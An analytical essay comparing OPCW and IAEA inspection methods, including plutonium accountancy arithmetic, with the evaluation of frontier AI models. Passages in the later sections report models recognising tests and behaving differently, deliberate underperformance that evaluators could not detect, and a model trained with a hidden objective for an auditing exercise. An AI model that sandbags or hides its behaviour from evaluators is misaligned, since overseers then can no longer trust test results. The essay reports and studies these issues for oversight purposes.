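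### What the chemical industry asked for and what it got

Chemical companies helped design this system. After the First World War, part of the US industry successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. By 1978 its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a complete ban. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, attributes the change partly to the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam. The companies also no longer made chemical weapons, and they wanted to help shape a treaty rather than receive a finished one.

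*Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) reports that chemical companies worried about the cost of compliance, shutdowns and the loss of confidential information. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes how the Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists, laid some of the groundwork by organising visits to plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum then advised the negotiators regularly.

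The companies got much of what they wanted, including advance notice, managed access and an annex on confidentiality. Routine inspections of most plants last no more than 24 hours, and no such plant has to accept more than two a year. During the American debate on ratification, the association said "we helped write the provisions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*.

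More surprisingly, industry also asked for wider inspections. The draft treaty had concentrated on makers of dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. In June 1991 the trade associations proposed random inspections of every plant in the world capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients. This would spread the burden and make it harder for a state to cheat in an ordinary factory. The negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The US government had liked the idea at first, but then realised it would expose sensitive military sites.

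A company that expects inspections has good reason to want its rivals' plants inspected too. The International Council of Chemical Associations was still asking for universal application and a "level playing field" in 2008.

Opponents of ratification predicted industrial espionage. At a 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty was introduced as "dangerously flawed" and open to abuse by foreign competitors. Before the first OPCW inspection, the Office of Technology Assessment had forecast that inspections would add only marginally to the threat, since spies had many other methods, and that companies could manage it with preparation. Companies also wanted the government to pay for damage that inspectors caused, and Congress accepted some liability in its 1998 act implementing the treaty.

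Trade secrets have kept inspectors out of other industries. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no inspectors.

AI may be closer to this second case. The chemical companies had already stopped selling what the treaty banned, so they benefited when an inspector found no nerve agent. AI developers, however, sell the product being examined. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both a bank's security team and a thief, so a bad finding could damage the developer's main product. The chemical industry's cooperation is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would agree to similar inspections.

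### Which government answers for an AI developer

The OPCW would take the matter up with the United States if an American chemical plant hid its records. No state has to answer internationally for what its AI developers disclose. If an American developer hid a test result from Britain's institute, Britain could complain to the company, but the US government would owe Britain no explanation.

Such a duty can cover even a weapons programme inherited from a previous government, as a recent case in Syria shows. In January 2026 OPCW staff visited a military base near Aleppo to see 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had left the base in December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The OPCW wrote to Syria's mission and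 circulated the letter to every member state, as an earlier decision required. Syria's new government promised to investigate and share the results.

Three government bodies already do parts of a National Authority's job for AI.

| Task | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect compulsory reports from companies | Yes | No | No |
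| Obtain access when a company refuses | Yes, through the Commission's powers | No | No |
| Act as the industry's contact for testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine models itself (the OPCW's job for chemicals) | Yes, or through appointed experts | Yes, mostly by agreement | Yes, mostly by agreement |
| Answer to an international inspectorate | No | No | No |

The AI Office comes closest to a National Authority, but most of the leading developers it supervises are foreign. It has power over them because they sell in Europe, whereas a National Authority has power over what is on its territory. Europe already has a better model in Euratom. Under the Euratom treaty, operators submit accounts of their nuclear material to the European Commission, whose inspectors check them. The Commission passes the accounts to the IAEA, which also sends its own inspectors. The AI Office is in a similar position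 to the Commission's nuclear inspectors, but there is no international body like the IAEA above it.

The British institute has more technical expertise than a National Authority needs but none of its legal power. In June 2025 the American centre became industry's main contact in the US government for testing. This resembles a National Authority's liaison role, except that companies are not required to submit declarations. The centre can also examine models without the developer's permission if their weights are public, and in 2025 it evaluated such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

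Even with a treaty, governments would have to agree on which state is responsible for each AI developer. Chemical plants don't move, and a state is responsible for every plant on its territory, including foreign-owned ones. An AI developer could have its headquarters in San Francisco, train a model in Texas and serve it from Ireland. Governments could assign responsibility based on the location of the headquarters, the data centre or the customers, and a developer could relocate at least some of these to find a more lenient government.

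### Trade secrets, rivals and lawsuits

A developer has ordinary business reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator with deep access may learn several competitors' methods in the same year, and its staff may later work for one of them. A developer that publishes an alarming result may lose customers to a rival that never ran the test. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The chemical industry's answer to this competitive problem was to have every company inspected.

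Lawsuits have a less predictable effect. A company that writes down a danger creates evidence that it knew, which gives it a reason not to look too hard. But a court may also blame a company for failing to look. In 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed the safety testing of the model he used. It isn't clear which effect is stronger for AI, since courts have decided few such cases.

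A private evaluator needs the developer to give it access to the next model, so it may soften the wording of its report without being asked. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. Evaluators may also have financial ties that readers don't know about. Epoch AI, a research group, built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which also got access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced a new model's high score on FrontierMath in December 2024.

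Good experimental evidence on this kind of dependence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other people rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Frontier AI developers usually still choose their outside evaluators, and few others get enough access to recheck the evaluators' results.

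OPCW inspectors don't depend on any particular company's goodwill, but they depend on money from the states they inspect. The organisation had to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025 because some members paid late. Member states also set the yearly number of industry inspections when they approve the OPCW's budget.

### Governments that want their own companies to win

Governments also protect their own interests and firms during inspections. The American act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Britain's National Authority has to satisfy the inspectors, but its stated aims also include protecting company secrets and keeping the inspectors within the treaty's limits. Nobody expects it to be neutral, which is one reason the inspectors come from outside.

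In AI, the interests of governments and companies may coincide more closely. The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. The month before, the Commerce Department had told its AI centre to test models and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek found the Chinese models less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well be correct, but the centre is part of a government with a declared interest in the result. In February 2025, Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services, so the government was seeking to work with a company whose models its own AI institute tested.

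The IAEA also has a conflict of interest, since its statute requires it both to promote nuclear energy and to check for diversion. But its Board includes rival governments, which have reason to notice if the agency favours one of them. A state that vouched for its own AI developers would need similar outside scrutiny. Otherwise, a favourable report might mean only that the government and the company wanted the same result.

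### Who does the inspecting, and what it pays

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks at who has done such work in the past. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published the analysis in June 2026. It came out of a two-day workshop and draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

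In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. The three researchers see this as strong precedent for institutional inspectors under a multilateral AI treaty. They argue that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The argument is sensible, but institutions did not supply the inspectors in slightly more than half of the multilateral cases, and the figures don't measure which arrangement worked better.

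Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the treaty parties did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor signs of large-scale computing, such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. Some anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, since states are reluctant to accuse one another. This monitoring might find an undeclared data centre, but it would help much less in judging whether a developer has described a known model honestly. That still requires people who can examine the model.

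Those people are expensive to hire. The same analysis puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Not every inspector would need to be a senior engineer, and some people accept less money for public work. Geoffrey Irving, for example, joined the British institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would lose inspectors when they knew the most about the companies likely to hire them.

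## Measuring: counting material and judging what a model can and will do

Inspectors who gain entry to a nuclear plant still need to work out whether any material is missing. The state has declared how much nuclear material should be there, and material that leaves one place has to turn up in another. People who evaluate AI models have neither of these advantages, so even excellent access may not give them a good measurement.

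### Balancing the books on plutonium

The IAEA's basic method is material accountancy, which works much like stocktaking in a shop. For each part of a plant, the operator records the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and measures what is left. The difference between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

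Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 560 kg at the end. According to the books it should have 600 kg, so its MUF is 40 kg.

How worrying this is depends on the kind of plant. The IAEA explains in its safeguards glossary that MUF should be zero where material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Any other figure means someone has made a mistake or taken something. For powders and liquids, the agency expects some MUF, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. The figure can even be negative, so that the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

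A state that wanted to take plutonium from its own plant could keep honest records and hope that inspectors would mistake the shortfall for measurement error. It could also falsify the records to hide the shortfall, for example by overstating how much plutonium went out with the waste. To guard against false records, inspectors take their own measurements and compare them with the operator's. They calibrate their instruments against samples whose composition an official body has certified, which gives both sides a common standard.

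The IAEA also judges how large a loss matters by using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one explosive device cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

Some critics think the IAEA's figures are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb, would take 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium with simple technology and 3 kg with advanced technology. Because the disagreement is over a number of kilograms, anyone can redo the IAEA's calculations with a different figure.

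### What a large plant could lose without an alarm

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. A large plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and balance its accounts annually. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% for such plants, so the standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) of the material unaccounted for, or MUF, would be about 80 kg.

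If inspectors will accept a false alarm in 5% of the years in which nothing is missing, they must set the alarm threshold for the MUF at about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. But someone who took exactly 132 kg would have an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard errors above the threshold. The total is about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

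A loss of 8 kg would barely register. It would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

These figures agree with the safeguards literature. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the detectable loss as 3.29 times the relative uncertainty times the amount of plutonium handled between stocktakings. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year instead of 8,000.

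The IAEA's outside advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with fewer than 5% false alarms. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the agency acknowledged it could not achieve this for one significant quantity. It adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect. That goal was missing from the agency's revised criteria in 1991, which Lyman suggests one could see as a way of hiding an embarrassing number.

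Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of reprocessing, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's view of the industry. The 1% figure is more open to question, because a modern plant might do better. The IAEA set it in the 1970s from operating experience, as a standard that plants should be able to meet, and still listed it in the 2022 edition of its glossary.

### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

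A plant can reduce the detectable loss by balancing its books more often, because less plutonium passes through between one balance and the next. For the same plant, the arithmetic is:

| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | Standard error at 1% | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

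This is slightly too favourable, because it ignores the error in measuring the stock itself and because 52 tests a year would produce two or three false alarms. If inspectors raise the weekly threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the detectable loss rises to about 7 kg. That is still below one significant quantity, and Miller also found that weekly balances could detect a sudden loss of 8 kg.

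Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment and measure what they find. A plant that did this weekly would never produce anything. Operators can instead use instruments to estimate the material in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, which is called near-real-time accountancy. How well this works depends on how good the estimates are. Even with weekly balances, a thief could take about 150 g a week, far too little for any single balance to reveal, and have enough for a bomb after a year.

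Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant had a system of this kind, which its operator and European inspectors described in 2001 as fully operational. In 2005 the operator discovered that a pipe had been leaking for months and had spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, inside the plant. The material accountants noticed the problem before the safety staff did, but it took them eight months.

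Seals and cameras compensate for some of this weakness by reducing how much plutonium inspectors have to remeasure. Kuperman and colleagues report that some plants seal their tanks of plutonium solution and film the spent fuel on its way to be cut up. They regard these measures as a supplement to accountancy, not a replacement, because much of a reprocessing plant consists of pipes, valves and pumps that nobody can seal or film.

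Explaining a large discrepancy can also take years. At a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, which opened in 1988, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator's instruments could estimate the stuck powder only to within about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that at least one significant quantity was missing.

The agency wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and remove the powder. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

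Material accountancy is much less precise than people who cite it as a model for AI tend to assume, but inspectors know roughly how imprecise it is. They can state how large a loss they would probably detect, and a critic such as Lyman can check that figure and object that it is too high.

### Asking whether a chemical is present

OPCW inspectors also add up quantities at some plants, but they usually take samples to find out whether a particular substance is present at all. The samples may come from a factory, a storage facility or the site of a reported attack. The OPCW can send them to designated laboratories in its member states, normally at least two for each case, so that no finding depends on a single laboratory.

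A laboratory has to earn this status in regular proficiency tests. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says the tests cover sample preparation, analysis, records of who handled each sample, and reporting. Participants receive samples to which another laboratory may have added weapons-related chemicals. They don't know which ones, and the number of possible chemicals is enormous. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a typical test as six samples in 15 days.

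In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory added seven chemicals and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. The chemicals included thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down in water. The OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A by identifying all seven with sufficient data. Eight earned a B, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data didn't adequately support any of them.

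A laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests to pass, according to a second notice from the OPCW (2026). The organisation can suspend a designated laboratory that does badly or withdraw its status. It also publishes the grades with the laboratories' names, so readers of a finding can check how reliable the laboratories behind it have been.

A negative result is harder to interpret. A chemist can report that a sample contained no nerve agent above the smallest amount the instruments can detect. But the inspectors may have scraped the wrong wall, or rain may have washed the agent away, so the result applies only to the sample, not the whole site.

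AI researchers have begun to run similar exercises, using models with planted flaws. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Later that year, Britain's AI Security Institute ran an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell which models they were.

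Exercises like these could qualify AI evaluators much as spiked samples qualify chemists. So far they are research projects, and evaluators do not have to pass them before testing frontier models. It is also unclear how closely a planted flaw resembles one that arises by accident in training, whereas the thiodiglycol in a test sample is the same substance an inspector would find at a real site.

### Why an AI test is different from a stocktaking

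Evaluators typically test for a dangerous capability by giving a model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and counting how many it completes. This count is very different from a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF).

A calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF) begins with a declaration of how much material there should be. An AI developer can't make a comparable declaration, because it doesn't know everything its model can do and has to find out by testing, as outsiders do. An inspector could usefully check whether a developer reported its test results honestly, but even honestly reported results might be a poor guide to what the model can do.

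AI tests also have no common unit. The United Nations panel reports top scores of 88% on FrontierMath and 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Nobody can meaningfully add these scores, or conclude from them that AI is twice as good at mathematics as at other subjects.

The closest thing to a common unit is how long a task takes a skilled person. The panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. This measure works well for comparing models, but nobody has established how many hours of software work correspond to a dangerous cyberattack, so it has no threshold equivalent to the 8 kg.

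The more basic problem is that capabilities aren't conserved the way material is. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a tank, the tank contains 8 kg less, whereas copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A model's abilities can also grow after training when a user gives it better tools. An evaluator therefore can't discover a hidden ability by looking for a shortfall in a total.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

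A model's score depends on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out its full ability. A score of 40% is therefore a minimum, because somebody with better prompts or more time may get the model to complete more of the tasks.

Repeated attempts can make a model much more likely to succeed at least once. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt. A test that allows one attempt will probably record a failure. An attacker using the same model who can make 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95^50), and will know which one worked.

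Refusals also lower scores. A model that knows a good deal about nerve agents may score zero on a test about them because its developer trained it to decline such questions. Users sometimes find ways around refusals, so evaluators like to test a version without the refusal training. They may also train the model further on the task to see how quickly it improves. Both usually require the developer's help.

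A score can also overstate what a model can do. The UN panel warns that models may memorise published answers during training and then do worse on new questions, which is why evaluators increasingly keep their tests private. Other tests can no longer distinguish between the best models because those models get almost everything right. The panel favours tests in which models work on realistic tasks in a changing environment, but these are expensive, and few organisations have invested enough to build them.

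When evaluators report that a model can't do something dangerous, they normally mean that they tried to get the model to do it for a certain time, with certain methods, and didn't succeed. Readers can judge such a finding only if they know how hard the evaluators tried. Even then they have no equivalent of the 3.3 standard errors, because nobody has a formula for how much ability evaluators are likely to miss with a given amount of effort.

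### What 300 clean trials can prove

Many of the risks people worry about depend on a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when people use it. A model may be able to delete a company's files but almost never do it. Capability is the most that anyone can get a model to do, while propensity is how often it does something, which depends on its instructions, tools and situation.

Suppose testers run 300 trials and the model never misbehaves. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

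So many people use these models that even a low failure rate could produce many failures. At a rate of 1%, ten million uses would produce 100,000. The actual number might be far lower, or zero, but 300 trials can't establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in a million uses, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary tasks but once in a hundred when its instructions conflict. If conflicting instructions arise in 0.1% of uses, ten million uses will produce about 110 failures. If customers start giving the model more complicated work and conflicts arise in 5% of uses, the number rises to about 5,000, although the model hasn't changed.

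The amount of plutonium in a sealed can is the same whatever its owner plans to do with it, so an IAEA inspector can measure it without considering those plans. But an evaluator who wants to measure a model's propensity has to predict how millions of people will use the model.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use because it can tell that it is being tested. The UN panel calls this ability, known as evaluation awareness, an "emerging challenge". It warns that a model could temporarily do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or on its own.

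In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability by showing frontier models a mixture of records from tests and from real use, and asking which were which. The best models did far better than chance but worse than the human comparison group. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites a detection accuracy of up to 80% from another source. Such figures depend heavily on how artificial the tests are, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would recognise a different set of tests.

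Developers report similar behaviour in their system cards. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it disclosed that the model's responses in safety tests had sometimes expressed a suspicion that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This experiment is more informative than a count of suspicious remarks, because a model can mention a test and still behave normally, or recognise one without mentioning it.

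The problem affected an outside assessment in early 2026, when Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic published this in the system card, so readers at least knew that Apollo had not reached a finding.

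Some tests remain useful despite evaluation awareness. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 80% of them. Of 300 trials, only the 60 it didn't recognise provide evidence of its behaviour in real use. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is then about 5% instead of 1%, or 500,000 failures in ten million uses. If it recognises 99% of the tests, only three trials count, and the result is almost meaningless. However, evaluators don't know which trials to count.

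One response is to build tests from records of real use. Another is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, although the panel cautions that this helps only if people can understand the reasoning and it reflects what the model is doing. Developers can also examine real conversations after release, which avoids the problem of artificial tests, but by then harm may already have happened. The panel adds that no common standard exists for examining conversations while protecting users' privacy, and that developers can't see how people use downloaded models.

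### Whether an evaluator has to match the model

Rost sees a deeper problem with applying the IAEA's methods to AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the country they inspect, but Rost argues that an evaluator must be as capable as an AI system to verify its capabilities. Tests can also show that a system has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. A proposal for an AI agency that ignored these differences would copy the IAEA's structure without the methods that make its findings credible.

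The first claim seems too strong, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An evaluator who cannot break into a well-defended computer can still see whether a model has done so. A weak chess player can show that a program is better than every human by counting its wins.

Rost notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has documented models completing cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience, and treats this as evidence that models are outgrowing their evaluators. But the institute's staff could still document this performance, since they needed only enough expertise to design suitable tasks and recognise success, not necessarily as much as the model has.

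Rost's argument works better where nobody can simply check the result. Evaluators can't safely test whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus by following the advice themselves. They have to rely on experts, who may not recognise a good method they have never seen. It is also hard to check whether a model has hidden a subtle flaw in a large computer program. Evaluators can get help from another AI model, but then they have to establish that they can trust it.

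AI evaluators can't prove that a capability is absent, but nuclear and chemical inspectors can't prove absence either. A chemist can't prove that a whole site is free of nerve agent, and the IAEA can't prove from its accounts that no plutonium is missing from a large plant. Undeclared activity elsewhere in a country is even harder to rule out. However, the chemist knows the smallest amount the instruments can detect, and the IAEA can calculate how much plutonium could be missing without its accounts showing it (264 kg). AI evaluators usually can't say how large a capability they might have missed.

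Inspectors of material also rely on the cooperation of the people they check. Lyman quotes designers of the Rokkasho safeguards, who considered "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in the system's success. The IAEA had to share the plant's analytical laboratory with the operator, which created a risk of tampering. Lyman doubts that such a system would work with a hostile government.

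The inspector's ability may matter less than whether the thing being measured can respond to the measurement. A state may try to deceive the IAEA, but its plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present. A model, however, can behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators of the most capable models may have to deal with both a developer that has reasons to look good and a model that changes its behaviour.

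### Counting chips instead

Because capabilities are hard to measure, some researchers would rather inspect the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The chips also come from few suppliers. The UN panel notes that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain, including chip design (NVIDIA) and the most advanced manufacturing (TSMC).

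*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether governments could use chips to verify a treaty on AI training. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome. Researchers would first have to develop affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections.

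Chips would suit material accountancy better than plutonium, which leaves residue in pipes. Chips are separate items that can be counted, so a data centre should have no material unaccounted for (MUF). Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that companies could submit confidential inventories of their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, modelled on the itemised stock lists that nuclear plants provide. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such lists.

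Inspectors could use an inventory to estimate how much computation a developer has carried out. If a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 100 days, it carries out about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the threshold of 10^25 above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, so a regulator can use the figure to decide which models to examine.

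The amount of computing power used in training doesn't show a regulator what a model can do. Two developers can use the same amount and get models of very different quality, depending on their data and methods. Methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using an eighth as many two years later. Baker notes that the threshold in a treaty would ideally change as algorithms improve. The IAEA has been able to use the same 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades because the physics of plutonium stays the same.

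A model can also become more capable without a large new training run if its developer gives it better tools or lets it use more computing power on each answer. Someone who downloads or steals a finished model needs no training run, and may have changed the model in ways that counting the original developer's chips would not reveal.

An inventory might still reveal a false declaration. If a company says it isn't training a large model but 10,000 of its chips have been running at high capacity for 100 days, inspectors can ask for an explanation. The company might have been running an existing model for customers, and the inspectors would need some way to check that. If it had been training a new model, they would have found an undeclared one, but somebody would still have to test it to learn whether it could plan a cyberattack.

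## Reaching a conclusion: compliance with a rule and judgments of danger

Nuclear inspectors can measure the plutonium in a tank of solution, but the IAEA's strongest conclusion about a state isn't a measurement. It covers nuclear work that the state may be hiding, and the agency reaches it by looking for signs of such work and finding none. The idea that nuclear inspectors measure things while AI evaluators can only offer opinions is therefore roughly right for the tank, but not for this conclusion.

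### How the IAEA evaluates a state

A group of IAEA staff evaluates each state. It normally includes inspectors who know the country's facilities and analysts who specialise in subjects such as satellite images or nuclear fuel production. They use three kinds of information. The state provides its accounts, the designs of its facilities and, if it has an Additional Protocol, descriptions of its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of sensitive equipment. The agency gathers more through its own inspections, samples and cameras. The rest includes scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and information from other governments, some of it from their intelligence services.

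The group then checks whether the three streams agree. Suppose a state declares that a laboratory has handled only natural uranium, which is about 0.7% the isotope uranium-235. An inspector wipes a bench with a cloth, and analysts find uranium particles on the cloth that are 20% uranium-235. The particles could have come from a secret enrichment plant or arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad.

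The agency asks the state to explain. It can compare the answer with import records and look for the same particles elsewhere. Under an Additional Protocol, it can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice. The agency closes the question if the explanation fits what it finds. Otherwise, the question can stay open for years, and the Director General can take it to the Board.

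### The grades of conclusion

At the end of this process the agency picks one of the standard conclusions that the state's agreements allow, which the IAEA sets out in its account of the method. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, has tabulated how many states received each for 2024:

| Agreements in force | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the "broader conclusion") | 75 |
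| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | None | 15 |
| Agreement covering only specific items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
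| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows | 5 |

Three more members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no comprehensive agreement in force, so the agency could not draw any conclusions about them. The number of states with the broader conclusion stayed at 75 for 2025, according to the European Union, while the agency was still working towards it for another 63.

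The first two rows differ by only one word, but a state can take more than a decade to get from "declared" to "all". The United Arab Emirates brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2010 and first received the broader conclusion for 2022. Rasheed (2026) explains in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the conclusion lets the agency apply "integrated safeguards", which combine its measures more efficiently and often mean fewer routine inspections. By JAEA's count, 71 of the 75 states had integrated safeguards in 2024.

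A lower grade is not necessarily a criticism. For 2025, the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared. In its statement, the European Union attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control and added that the agency had found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern.

The agency can also change its own standard. For 2023, it found that declared material remained in peaceful activities in all 45 states that had a comprehensive agreement and no Additional Protocol. For 2024, it reached that conclusion for only 31 and drew none for the other 14, which still had the outdated protocol. The IAEA cited its limited ability to verify there and the long time since the Board approved a better text in 2005. Conditions in the 14 countries need not have changed, because the agency had decided that it could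 no longer vouch for them on so little evidence.

### A judgment from finding nothing

To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, secretly produced or processed material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere else. It then concludes from these findings that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This step requires judgment because the conclusion covers the whole country, while the findings cover only what the agency has seen.

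Finding no signs of a hidden programme is stronger evidence that none exists when the agency was likely to notice such signs. Suppose 2% of states with a certain profile have a hidden programme, and the agency would spot signs of one 60% of the time. If it finds none, and innocent states never cause false alarms, the chance that a given state has one falls from 2% to about 0.8%. If the agency would spot signs only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 1.8%. These figures are invented. The IAEA publishes no real ones for hidden plants, and too few plants have come to light for anyone to calculate a detection rate.

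AI evaluators make the same kind of inference when they look for hidden goals in a model and find none. Neither they nor the IAEA can reliably quantify what they might have missed, so it is too simple to call nuclear conclusions objective and AI conclusions subjective.

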